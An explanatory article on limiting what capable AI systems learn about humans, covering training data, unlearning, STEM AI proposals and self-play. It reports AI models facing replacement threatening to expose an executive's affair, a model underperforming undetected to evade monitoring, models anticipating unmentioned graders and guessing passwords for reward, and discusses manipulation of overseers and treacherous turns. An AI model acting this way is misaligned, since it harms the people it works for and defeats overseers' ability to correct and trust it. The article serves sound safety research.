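# How much knowledge of humans can be left out of a capable AI system's training

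## What counts as knowledge of humans, and how a system acquires it

Most large AI systems learn from material that people wrote, recorded or rated, so they learn a great deal about people along with the skills their developers want. Some AI safety researchers have proposed building capable systems that learn far less about people, arguing that a system without a working model of human minds should be less able to deceive or manipulate anyone. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) sets out an early version of this proposal. A human model is any part of an AI system that represents or predicts what people think, want, approve of or do. A human-sparse domain is a field, such as chess or protein structure, whose training data and measure of success carry little information about human minds or society.

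Whether a system could design a drug or prove a theorem without knowledge of humans depends on which knowledge one has in mind. Whether a molecule blocks an enzyme does not depend on what the chemist hopes, and a proof assistant (software, such as Lean, that checks every step of a formal proof) accepts or rejects a proof regardless of anyone's opinion. But if the enzyme is a human one, the system needs some human biology, and in both cases a person chose the task. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles carry traces of whoever designed them, so requiring that a system know nothing at all about humans is too strict a standard.

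### Kinds of knowledge

Knowledge of humans can usefully be divided into five kinds: knowledge of human bodies and genomes; of language and its conventions; of human minds; of institutions and individuals; and of the system's own developers, overseers and tests.

Knowledge of bodies and genomes includes the shape of a human receptor, the sequence of a gene, and the dose of paracetamol that damages a liver. A drug designer needs it. It reveals little about what anyone believes, but knowledge of the brain is harder to separate from knowledge of the mind. For example, knowing the pharmacology of a sedative includes knowing when people stop paying attention.

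Language includes vocabulary, grammar, and conventions such as the one that makes "can you pass the salt?" a request. These conventions overlap with psychology. A listener who recognises irony has guessed that the speaker does not mean the words literally, which is why psychologists use irony to test whether someone understands other minds. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored above human level on tests of irony and other non-literal speech.

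Knowledge of minds covers people's beliefs, desires and errors. Theory of mind is the ability to infer what another agent believes, wants or intends, and researchers usually test it with the false-belief task. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) includes a story in which David stores wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is away. The model has to predict where David will look for it.

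A developer may be unable to leave this ability out separately, because a model may use the same components for tasks that don't involve people. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied two existing language models. They copied the output of single components from one prompt into another to see which components changed the answer. In the model they studied most closely, largely the same components mattered when a character's belief was out of date, when a photograph was out of date, and when a copied list in Python code kept its old values after the original changed. A signal extracted from the Python examples shifted the model's answers about beliefs roughly three quarters as far as a signal extracted from the belief stories.

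If that holds more widely, a system that had read only code might still develop a mechanism for tracking a mistaken belief. But the stories were simple, and Sahin and colleagues do not rule out further components that deal only with beliefs. Code would also leave out most facts about people, such as that they skim long documents, trust a confident tone, or dislike admitting a mistake.

Knowledge of institutions and individuals includes how a bank approves a transfer, which agency licenses a medicine, and what a particular user does for a living. A system can infer some of this while it is in use. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter rules that the model applies when a user is "known or predicted to be under 18".

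Knowledge of developers, overseers and tests is knowledge of the system's own situation, such as who trains it, who reads its logs and what a test looks like. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how one will be graded, rewarded or monitored, as opposed to reasoning about the task. Metagaming does not always require a theory of mind, because many graders are programs and a loophole in a program is a technical fact.

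Manipulation means influencing people by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses, rather than persuading them with accurate reasons. Knowledge of minds probably matters most for it. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a system with a good psychological model can infer what mistakes people will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will respond to its behaviour. Knowledge of overseers and tests matters almost as much, because a system can use it to work out who is worth deceiving and when they are watching. Facts about an individual help a system tailor its attempt, and facts about institutions help it identify whose approval counts. Manipulation usually happens through language, but a system cannot work out which lie would succeed from grammar alone. Knowledge of bodies and genomes matters least, so a system for drug design could know a great deal of human biochemistry and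 still lack most of what it would need to manipulate people.

### How the knowledge gets in

The largest source is pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Developers cut text into tokens, short chunks often a few characters long, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the average penalty. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to follow instructions.

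Such a model can learn about people without being deliberately taught. It predicts the word after "David thinks the wine is in the" more accurately if it keeps track of what David saw. Rivière and colleagues used a false-belief task to measure this ability throughout pretraining in two families of openly available models, Olmo2 and Pythia. The Pythia models, which had seen roughly a tenth as much text, stayed at chance whatever their size. The smallest Olmo2 model also stayed at chance, despite having seen much more text than the Pythia models. Only the two larger Olmo2 models improved, late in pretraining, after seeing orders of magnitude more language than a person encounters in a lifetime. A small model, or one trained on little text, may therefore fail to learn about minds even without filtering, so an experiment on such a model would make any method of exclusion look effective.

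Pretraining also supplies knowledge of AI systems and their overseers, because people write about both. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that such text affects how a model later behaves. Adding invented documents in which an AI system behaves well improved the model's behaviour more than filtering out discussion of AI systems behaving badly.

The strongest general models of late 2026 are trained on enormous amounts of human text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, over a billion images and more than a million hours of audio, some of it conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models. Mythos 5.1 also leads on most of the protein-design and other life-science benchmarks that the company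 ran, so the same model has both skill at drug design and broad knowledge of people from the internet. Training a capable model on little data about humans would depart sharply from this practice.

A system also acquires knowledge of humans through feedback. After pretraining, developers refine the base model in post-training. According to Anthropic's public notice on model training, the model produces several responses to a prompt and human reviewers rate them for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. Much of this stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. How much the score conveys about humans depends heavily on its source. Human ratings carry information about what people approve of, as does a second model trained to predict those ratings, which is literally a human model. A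 score from a proof assistant or the final result of a chess game carries very little such information.

Automatic scoring can reward knowledge of people even when no reviewer rates the model's work. During the training of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that a few computer-use tasks opened on a login screen without giving the model a password. Those tasks rewarded it for guessing common credentials such as "admin / admin123", so they favoured a model that knew people often choose easily guessed passwords.

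The same document reports that in most of the longer coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning, the model's written reasoning referred to a grader that its instructions had not mentioned. The rate barely rose afterwards, which suggests that the expectation of a grader predated this stage. In the exercises meant to train good conduct, the rate was about 5% by the end.

The remaining way for a system to acquire knowledge of humans is through use. A deployed system reads its user's messages, files and search results, and can draw on them without any change to its weights. Even a theorem prover trained on no human text would learn something about its user from a badly worded request, and more from access to the user's email. Developers can also train models on what a system sees in use. OpenAI, for example, may train its models on people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding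 product Codex, subject to their settings and opt-outs. Controlling only the pretraining data would therefore not stop a system from learning about humans through use.

### What "removed" can mean

A developer who says a subject has been removed from a model may mean that the model does not show knowledge of the subject, does not contain that knowledge, or cannot easily regain it. In practice, a model can meet one of these conditions but not another.

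A model trained to refuse medical questions still has plenty of medical knowledge, even though its answers don't show it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) argue that pretraining gives a model its capabilities more or less indiscriminately and that post-training only draws them out in usable form. An adversary can recover the knowledge with a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals) or a little further training.

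A benchmark scores a model's answers, which may not reflect what it knows. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, and a model that guesses on four-option questions will get about 25%. A score near that level may mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that it did not understand the format. Wording alone can also decide the result. Rivière and colleagues found that the largest Olmo2 model scored above chance on false-belief stories ending "David thinks the wine is in the" and below chance when they ended "David goes to get the wine from the". A capable model can also fail on purpose. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Finally, a low score means little without a comparison. Rathi and Radford gave up on medical benchmarks for their smaller models because even those trained on unfiltered data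 scored too low for filtering to make a visible difference.

Establishing whether a model contains some knowledge is harder, because the weights do not store documents that a developer could look up and delete. The best evidence is usually a record of the training data, and such records have gaps. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, could produce basic French although its developers had trained it on English documents, a few of which quoted a phrase or two of French.

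No one appears to have published an experiment that removes human minds and society as a whole from a large model's training, so the evidence has to come from experiments on other subjects. Rathi and Radford trained models on educational web text after filtering out medical material, while trying to preserve neighbouring subjects such as biology. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical examination questions. Yet a simple classifier using the models' internal activity could still tell medical words from other words almost as well as it could with an unfiltered model.

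The relearning test measures how easily a model regains removed knowledge by training it further on the removed subject and tracking how fast the knowledge returns. Rathi and Radford compared their filtered models with one that had learned medicine normally and then gone through unlearning, a change to a trained model meant to make it lose chosen knowledge. Before the extra training, the unlearned model predicted medical text much worse than the filtered models did, so by that measure it seemed to know the least medicine. But it then caught up with an ordinary model using about a thirteenth of the medical text that the most strictly filtered model needed. A model filtered by whole documents instead of single tokens needed about one and a half times as much text as the unlearned model. Much of the medical knowledge was apparently still in the unlearned model's weights, though the model could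 not use it until a little training restored it.

A relearning test also needs a reference point, since any capable model can learn a new subject from enough text. The natural choice is a model that was never trained on the subject. If the tested model learns the subject much faster than that, it suggests some knowledge remained. A related measure, compute slowdown, compares the training compute of a filtered model with the compute an unfiltered model needs to perform equally well on the removed subject. Neither test measures what a model can learn from its prompt. The filtered models in the medical experiment, which had 1.8 billion parameters (individual weights), repeated medical words from the question and almost always misused them. A far larger model with a whole textbook in its prompt might do better.

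## The safety case for leaving humans out, and the objections

Proposals to limit what an AI system knows about people predate today's chatbots. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, described one in *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on the reference website Arbital. A genie here is an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks for its users. A behaviorist genie would understand materials and machines extremely well but model minds only in ways its designers had approved beforehand. The name refers to the behaviorists of B. F. Skinner's day, when psychologists thought it disreputable to discuss what went on inside people's heads.

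Yudkowsky hoped that this one restriction would ease several problems at once. A system that cannot model its programmers in depth should have trouble deceiving or manipulating them. It should also be less likely to simulate people in such detail that the simulations have feelings, to redesign itself, or to reason about hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe. Its skill with materials and machines might still be enough to change the world's prospects.

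The restriction would be hard to enforce because the genie would need a reliable way to detect when it was modelling a human or something humans had partly affected, which in a city is nearly everything. Yudkowsky considered a system that recognises such cases and handles them with a small set of approved models. He also considered one that never improves itself and whose algorithms its designers fully understand, so that human monitors could approve each new subject. But the monitors could not keep up if the system tried to start a new line of thought about humans every second.

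The modern version of the idea relies more on the choice of training data. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a virtual world is much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. They also give the fullest account of why a developer might want to avoid such models.

### Independent audits

Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people would want on reflection from the substitutes that a system can learn from, such as what people approve of after a limited review. The two usually match, but they diverge under Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once someone optimises for it.

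Their example is an AI system that designs public transport for a new city. The developers test it on invented cities in an isolated environment and study the designs along with the supporting figures and arguments. Everything looks sensible, but whether they should trust the system with the real city depends on why. A system with information only about tunnels, traffic and timetables will impress the planners mainly by producing good designs, while one that also has information about planners might impress them by choosing figures they find reassuring. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore want an independent audit, in which the system's output carries as little information as possible about the human judgement that will check it.

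Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a system produces 1,000 designs, of which 100 are good. The planners approve 90 of the good designs and 45 of the 900 bad ones, so an approved design is good with probability 90/135, or 0.67. Now suppose the system is no worse at design and the planners are just as careful, but a human model makes the bad designs more convincing. If the planners still approve 90 good designs but now approve 450 bad ones, the probability that an approved design is good falls to 90/540, or 0.17.

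The calculation assumes that a human model doesn't improve the designs. But it might improve them a great deal, because a system that knows people avoid dark underpasses will put the stations in better places. With the other numbers unchanged, the share of good designs would have to rise from 10% to about 53% for approval to be as strong a sign of a good design as it was originally. So the argument depends on whether knowledge of people improves a system's work more than it improves its ability to win approval. Kumar and Garrabrant do not estimate either effect.

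Leaving out human models does not make an audit fully independent. When developers reject a flawed design, debug the system and try again, they gradually select for systems whose flaws they fail to notice. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation. They consider it weaker than the optimisation done by a system with a human model, because it acts only when a person rejects something. A system with a human model can test every candidate design against that model before anyone sees the result. They compare this to a student preparing for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject, which makes a higher score weaker evidence of what the student knows.

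### Bugs, threats and simulated people

Developers may also build a system slightly different from the one they intended. Kumar and Garrabrant want such systems to be safe too, and they argue that a faulty system is more dangerous if it knows what people care about. In their toy example, a bug reverses the sign of the system's objective. A puzzle-solver with this bug avoids solving puzzles, whereas a system built to satisfy human preferences works to frustrate them.

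OpenAI had a small-scale bug of this kind while training GPT-2 on human ratings. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, which would usually have produced gibberish. But the same change also reversed a penalty that kept the model's output close to ordinary language, so the model learned to write fluent text that raters would score lowest. OpenAI had told its raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and the model came to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. The bug could not have had this result if the training had included no information about what people find offensive.

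This argument applies only to the very worst outcomes, and it doesn't mean that leaving out knowledge of humans makes an AI safe in general. A powerful system that tried to solve puzzles without limit could still kill everyone by taking the resources they need to live, though it would have less reason to do anything to human minds in particular.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about threats. If a system accurately represents its users' values and acts on them, an outsider can pressure it by threatening what those users care about. This seems to be the weakest of their arguments. Anyone with goals is open to threats, including a loyal human employee, and building a system with no concern for its users' values sacrifices a lot to protect it from them.

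Two further arguments apply mainly to very detailed models of humans, and not to a system that merely knows people dislike stairs. The first concerns "mind crime", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for mistreating beings that exist inside a computation and can suffer. If a system predicts a person by simulating them closely enough, the simulation may share whatever makes the person matter morally. The second is that predicting someone who plans may require a component that plans, and that component could end up with aims of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant think this adds only a little risk.

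### Telling manipulation from ordinary modelling

Kumar and Garrabrant wrote in 2019 that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space". Discussing this closeness in a recorded conversation with Rohin Shah of DeepMind in February 2021, Garrabrant mainly stressed that an overseer who inspects a system's internal workings will find it very hard to tell manipulation from legitimate modelling. He also believes that a system that models people is likely to start manipulating them, but he emphasised this less.

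Suppose two systems each explain a proposal to a government official, one trying to make itself understood and the other trying to get a bad proposal past her. Both represent what she believes, what worries her and how she will react to each sentence, so their internal activity may look almost the same. A system that designs transistors has no need to represent the official, so any sign that it is doing so is a warning.

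Garrabrant guessed that twenty years of serious effort might produce tools that could distinguish thinking about physics from thinking about humans. He saw no hope of tools that could distinguish a system trying to manipulate its overseer from one using its human model as intended. He would therefore prohibit all thinking about humans, harmless or not, if the permitted subjects were useful enough.

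On this view, leaving out knowledge of humans helps partly by making bad behaviour easier to spot. But the developer then needs working inspection tools as well as a suitable training set. The boundary between reasoning about people and other reasoning may also be less clean than Garrabrant hoped. If models track mistaken beliefs and outdated Python lists with largely the same components, as Sahin and colleagues' results suggest, a detector built around those components could flag ordinary programming.

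Reasoning about agents in general is another borderline case. A system could plan against whoever was running it without knowing that they were human. Garrabrant considered such reasoning less dangerous than knowledge of humans but still worrying, and he was unsure whether a very powerful system could do without it. If it couldn't, he said, many plans would fail.

Shah agreed that oversight becomes harder as a system's task gets closer to manipulation. He was much more optimistic that overseers would manage anyway, by inspecting what a model has learned, testing it on difficult cases and giving feedback on its reasoning.

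### STEM AI

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) turned the idea into a specific plan he called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use inspection tools to check that its reasoning never involved anything outside its sandbox. Hubinger, then at MIRI, assessed this and ten other plans against the same four criteria.

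He considers a training objective outer aligned if people would be happy with a system that fully pursued it. He thinks STEM AI probably fails this test. An ideal problem-solver would have reasons to gather resources and resist interference whatever the problem was, and this would bring it into conflict with humans.

Inner alignment concerns whether training produces a system that pursues the intended objective. The hope is that a model that never considers the outside world will never reach the harmful strategies. But Hubinger points out that the model could, while working, create another model that does consider the outside world. He suggests either preventing the system from searching internally for ways to reach a goal, or ensuring that any such search aims only at the immediate answer and ignores later consequences. He expects both to be easier if the system doesn't model humans, because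 modelling an agent makes a system more likely to become one.

The remaining tests concern competition. Training competitiveness is whether a developer with a reasonable lead could train a system this way without losing that lead. Hubinger left the question open in 2020. He cited progress on theorem proving and protein folding but did not know whether it would extend to harder problems as well as language modelling would. General models such as Claude Mythos 5.1 have since become strong rivals on scientific tasks.

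Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the work people want from advanced AI. STEM AI could not do all of it, but Hubinger argues that cures for major diseases or advances in nanotechnology could be worth more than everything else advanced AI might offer. They might also give their owner enough of an advantage to invest heavily in making other kinds of AI safe.

Hubinger's most serious complaint is that STEM AI cannot help with alignment research, meaning work on making AI systems do what people want. It is the only one of his eleven plans with this defect. The plan is safe only because the system never thinks about humans, and aligning an AI with humans requires thinking about them. New technology from a STEM AI could help others build powerful systems without making those systems safer.

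This is probably too strong as a statement about all safety research. Kumar and Garrabrant list several problems that may not require human models, such as measuring a system's side effects and containing it securely. An AI system that is good at mathematics or engineering could contribute to these, though it would be of little help in deciding which side effects people mind. Hubinger suggests using STEM AI to develop whole-brain emulation, the detailed copying of a human brain in software, so that the copies could help with alignment, but he doubts that this would work. Garrabrant described a similar scheme, which he called silly. A science system would help build an enormous computer and brain scanners so that simulated people could do the careful thinking. Both schemes leave human values to the simulated people rather than to the system without human models.

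### Usefulness

The most obvious objection is that people want AI systems to do things for them, and written objectives nearly always leave out something that matters. If developers ask a system only to minimise travel time, it may propose knocking down a hospital to straighten a railway line. Researchers turned to human feedback largely because nobody could write down everything a good plan should take into account.

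Counting bits makes the objection more precise. Each bit of information about what people want halves the range of behaviours a system must choose among, so singling out one behaviour from a million takes about twenty bits. A general rule such as "prefer plans with few side effects" provides a few bits. Running someone's household would take far more, and a system with enough information to do it well would have a good model of humans, even if its developers had not intended it to.

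Kumar and Garrabrant largely accept this. They reply that people would have to translate a useful goal into a task with a clear measure of success before giving it to the system. That can work in a human-sparse domain, where an experiment or a proof assistant can check the result. Even these tasks contain some information about people, but far less than a conversation does.

People must still solve much of the original problem after the translation. Even a perfect theorem prover would not by itself make the future better, because someone must choose the theorems and decide what to do with the results. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that giving a few people, or everyone, access to an extremely capable system of this kind would not obviously turn out well. The reply suits a developer who wants a new battery better than one who hopes to replace a government department.

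### Oversight

Excluding human models can also conflict with supervising a system closely. Shah began the 2021 conversation by arguing that how much a system learns about people depends largely on its task, and less on the source of its feedback. If the task is physics, a system can learn from human feedback and still know little about humans.

Garrabrant answered that many safety methods have people judge a system's reasoning as well as its answer. In iterated amplification, for example, a model learns from a person working with AI helpers, then becomes the new helper, and the process repeats. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. No one has a neutral standard for good reasoning that could replace these people, so the model learns something about how they think and what they accept.

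Shah conceded the point during the conversation. Using figures he said he had made up, he suggested that feedback on reasoning might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, but increase it by only 1% in a system for sales or marketing. If he is roughly right, close supervision adds back proportionally more human information in the fields where leaving it out is most practical.

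A developer can avoid this by scoring only results, as in chess. But then nobody guides the reasoning, and training may produce methods that no human can follow. Garrabrant accepted that this might be the larger danger, but he thought the two risks differ in kind and that researchers understand neither well enough to abandon either approach. Shah also thought both approaches carried risk, but he judged the one with human oversight more than a hundred times as likely to work, after accounting for the need for a plan to use the system.

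The disagreement is mostly about how well people will be able to supervise advanced AI. Those who expect supervision to work have good reason to accept that it gives the system information about humans, while those who expect it to fail think that information mainly helps the system get past its supervisors.

### Learning to reason without people

Human text also contains many examples of reasoning. People have learned to split a problem into parts, check a result another way and give up on an unpromising idea, and a model can pick up these habits by predicting what they write. A system without such examples has to discover the habits itself, which Shah compared to rerunning something like evolution. He cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as proof that some superhuman science is possible without human models. But he would have bet against training a good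 general scientific reasoner this way.

Garrabrant replied that developers could build in what they know about good reasoning without having a system imitate people. He doubted that how people actually make decisions was a much better guide than their ideas about how they should. Shah disagreed, though neither was confident. The question is partly empirical, and testing narrow systems can answer only some of it. Success at one well-defined task does not show that a system could choose its own research problems, or move from physics to biology when a problem required it.

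Having to search for ways of reasoning uses resources and also raises a safety concern. Garrabrant acknowledged that a broad search could produce a system that works in an alien way and is therefore hard to understand. Leaving out human examples might make a system less able to understand people and also make its own workings harder to follow.

### Whether developers would accept the cost

Paul Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification, made two objections in a comment on Arbital's entry. The first was that it would be "shocking" if people accepted such a large loss of effectiveness for safety. He thought the idea would become relevant only if every other reasonable way of controlling AI had failed and the world, or a group that had taken control of it, was extremely well coordinated.

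Current practice supports him, since the leading general models learn from vast amounts of human text. The best reply is that how much is lost depends on what the system is for. A pharmaceutical company may not care whether a system that designs molecules can hold a conversation. Shah thinks the full plan is unlikely to succeed, but he still favours steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. This would reduce the incentive to build systems that are good at influencing people, without requiring anyone to give up human text altogether.

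Christiano's second objection was that the restriction would not make the problem much easier. He found it hard to imagine developers who could control an AI system until it started thinking about people and then lost control. He argued that such a system must have something deeply wrong with it that would cause trouble one way or another. Yudkowsky partly agrees, granting in his entry that a behaviorist genie would still require most of the work needed to make any genie safe. The restriction is more attractive as a second line of defence that might limit the damage if the other work contained a mistake.

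That defence may weaken as systems become more capable. Shah mostly accepted that a somewhat superhuman science system could not carry out a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough not to. But at much higher levels of ability, he found such a system more frightening than one trained with human oversight. If it had goals, it might seek resources, investigate the world that contained them, and learn about humans very quickly. Garrabrant said he did not want to rely on such systems forever and agreed that the plan postponed the problem of human values.

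MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* reaches a similar judgement about a system trained only on medicine. Such a system might deliver cures for cancer and many diseases of ageing before it showed any of the warning signs that Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model, displayed. But general intelligence helps with some medical problems, and a system that kept improving at medicine would eventually begin to reason about the larger world behind the medical facts. On this account, the developers would have to stop improving the system in time, because a narrow training set would not make it safe to continue indefinitely.

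### Recent proposals

A later proposal would remove much less. In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, the law professor Martin Skladany calls for a legal ban on training AI models on behavioural economics and neuroscience. The ban would include research on framing, loss aversion, anchoring and the effects of reward and time pressure on decisions. He would allow exceptions for some medical, public health and educational systems. Developers would document their compliance and disclose random samples of their data, and governments and paid hackers would try to extract the banned material from finished models.

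Skladany opens with tests that Anthropic reported in 2025. Chatbots with access to an executive's email discovered that the company planned to replace them, and they often threatened to reveal the executive's affair. The example shows the limits of Skladany's proposal to ban research on human weaknesses from training data. A model could learn from novels and newspapers, without a paper on loss aversion, that a married executive might give in to such a threat. Skladany concedes that AI might work out human weaknesses from ordinary communication, but he doesn't think this justifies leaving the research in. A ban might still remove some of the more specialised techniques.

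Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, takes almost the opposite approach. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued for what he calls Scientist AI, which would use nearly all the data and techniques behind current models. Developers would train it to model what is true, instead of predicting what a person would say or producing answers that people rate highly. He believes it need not cost more than current systems and could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees.

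A Scientist AI would know a lot about people, including those who check its work. Bengio's plan relies on training the system to have no tendency to use this knowledge against them. Developers would accept this approach far more readily than giving up most of their data. But if the training failed, the system would already have the model of humans that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to leave out.

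## Games: learning by self-play without human examples

The best-known AI systems to reach superhuman skill without learning from people play board games. They learned by self-play, which means playing against copies of themselves to improve. In 2017, the Google laboratory DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, the first system to master Go this way. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had first learned to predict the moves of human experts and later beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and trained without human games. DeepMind (2017) gave practical reasons for doing without human knowledge, saying that it can be expensive, unreliable or unavailable.

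### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a training loop that combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win.

The search improves on these first suggestions by trying out 1,600 continuations for each move in the game. At every step of a continuation, it follows the move with the highest total of two numbers: the average result of the continuations that have used that move so far, and a bonus that grows with the network's probability for the move and shrinks each time the search tries it. The search therefore begins with the moves the network favours and shifts towards those that turn out well. It then turns the number of times it tried each move into a new set of probabilities, usually much better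 than the network's own. The program uses these to pick its move, and plays both sides until the game ends.

Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the following loss:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σₐ *π*ₐ log *p*ₐ + *c*‖*θ*‖²

Here *z* is the result of the game, +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost, and *v* is the network's forecast of it, so the first term penalises bad forecasts. In the second term, which sums over all moves, *π*ₐ is the search's probability for move *a* and *p*ₐ is the network's. This term is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. If the search gives two moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the network gives each of them 0.5, the term is 0.69. It falls to 0.61 if the network comes to match the search. In the last term, *θ* stands for the network's weights, ‖*θ*‖² is the sum of their squares, and *c* is a small constant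 (0.0001). This term discourages large weights, which helps stop the network from merely memorising its games.

The improved network then guides the search in the next games, which produces better moves to learn from. People invented Go and supplied the rules, a scoring method, a network whose grid matches the board, and the fact that rotating a position does not change its value. But no part of the loss depends on human judgments of moves.

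### The comparison with human examples

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat that version 100 games to 0.

To find out what human examples would have added, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict human moves recorded on an online Go server. The player that used this network was stronger at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within a day. The human-trained network was still better at predicting human moves. It predicted 54.3% of the moves in a set of professional games, against 49.0% for the self-taught network and 51.3% for a larger one that had taught itself for 40 days. The paper is inconsistent about which network better predicted the winners of those games. It was the human-trained network according to the text,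 but the self-taught one according to a table.

The larger self-taught system also beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master had learned from human games before improving through self-play. It also used hand-designed features, so the match does not isolate the effect of the human games.

A system that becomes good at a task will predict competent people fairly well, even if its training data leaves out knowledge of humans. A Go player often has hundreds of legal moves, yet a network that had never seen a human game chose the professional's move about half the time, because both often found the best move. Such a system has much less basis for predicting the mistakes people make.

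AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later favoured variations that professionals had not known. It was slow to learn ladders, which are long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

### What followed

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program made by removing the parts of the method that were specific to Go. AlphaZero also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish it won 28 games and lost none, although some people later contested the conditions. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. During training it discovered, and often played,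 the twelve openings most popular with human players online.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that a game-playing method could be both general and strong. The method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) learned to predict the consequences of its moves instead of relying on the rules during its search, as AlphaZero had. It also learned to play Atari video games. Researchers have since built related training loops for theorem proving and coding tasks.

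Games suit this method unusually well because a program can easily play millions of them and the rules determine every result. Success at games therefore does little to resolve Shah's doubt about training a general scientific reasoner this way.

Garrabrant's worry that such systems might reason in alien ways also has some basis in games, though people can learn at least part of what these systems discover. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), DeepMind researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero and taught some of them to four grandmasters, who then did better on positions that illustrated those concepts.

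### Why an opponent needs no model

Go, chess and shogi are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the first player's expected score when she uses strategy *x* and her opponent uses strategy *y*. Each of her strategies has a worst case, the lowest score any opponent could hold it to. An optimal strategy is one with the best worst case, and that score is the value of the game:

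*V* = maxₓ minᵧ *u*(*x*, *y*)

By definition, the optimal strategy earns at least *V* on average against any opponent, human or program. In a balanced game, a player who uses it does not lose on average. She needs no information about her opponent, and suitable self-play methods converge on such a strategy if they have enough computing power.

In a zero-sum game, an AI system that overestimates its opponent will score at least as much as it predicted. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the system moves left or right and a human then replies. The system goes right, where the human's best reply would leave it with 3 points, but the human makes a mistake and the system gets 7.

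A player in such games doesn't need a model of the opponent to get this guarantee, but can win more with one. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each option a third of the time earns zero on average against anyone. If an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, a player who knows this can always choose paper, winning half the rounds and losing a quarter, for an average of 0.25 points a round.

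Real systems also only approximate an optimal strategy, so they can achieve superhuman results against people and still have large weaknesses that a determined opponent can find. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA on a two-player version of Diplomacy, a board game in which players secretly write orders for their armies, then reveal them together. DORA learned entirely by self-play and scored an average of 78% against top human players, after a statistical correction for luck. But a program the researchers trained specifically to beat DORA won 90.5% of its games against it. Letting DORA search more possible orders during play reduced this only to 85.8%.

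### Partners and conventions

Self-play has a different problem when players need to cooperate. Suppose two players each choose left or right without talking, and both score 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. Two copies of a system can learn to score 1 every time by settling on a side. The rules favour neither side, so which one they settle on depends on chance during training.

When the system is paired with people who choose left nine times in ten, it scores 0.9 on average if it settled on left and 0.1 if it settled on right. Self-play is equally likely to settle on either side, so the system's expected score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. A system that had learned this human habit would choose left and have an expected score of 0.9. More self-play cannot close the gap, because the copies already have a perfect score with each other.

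The missing knowledge is one bit, and the system does not need the reason people prefer left. It could also learn the habit during play. If people choose independently each round, a system that repeats its partner's last choice scores 0.82 on average from the second round (0.9² + 0.1²). But this rule is still a very small model of a human, because it uses the partner's past behaviour to predict the next choice.

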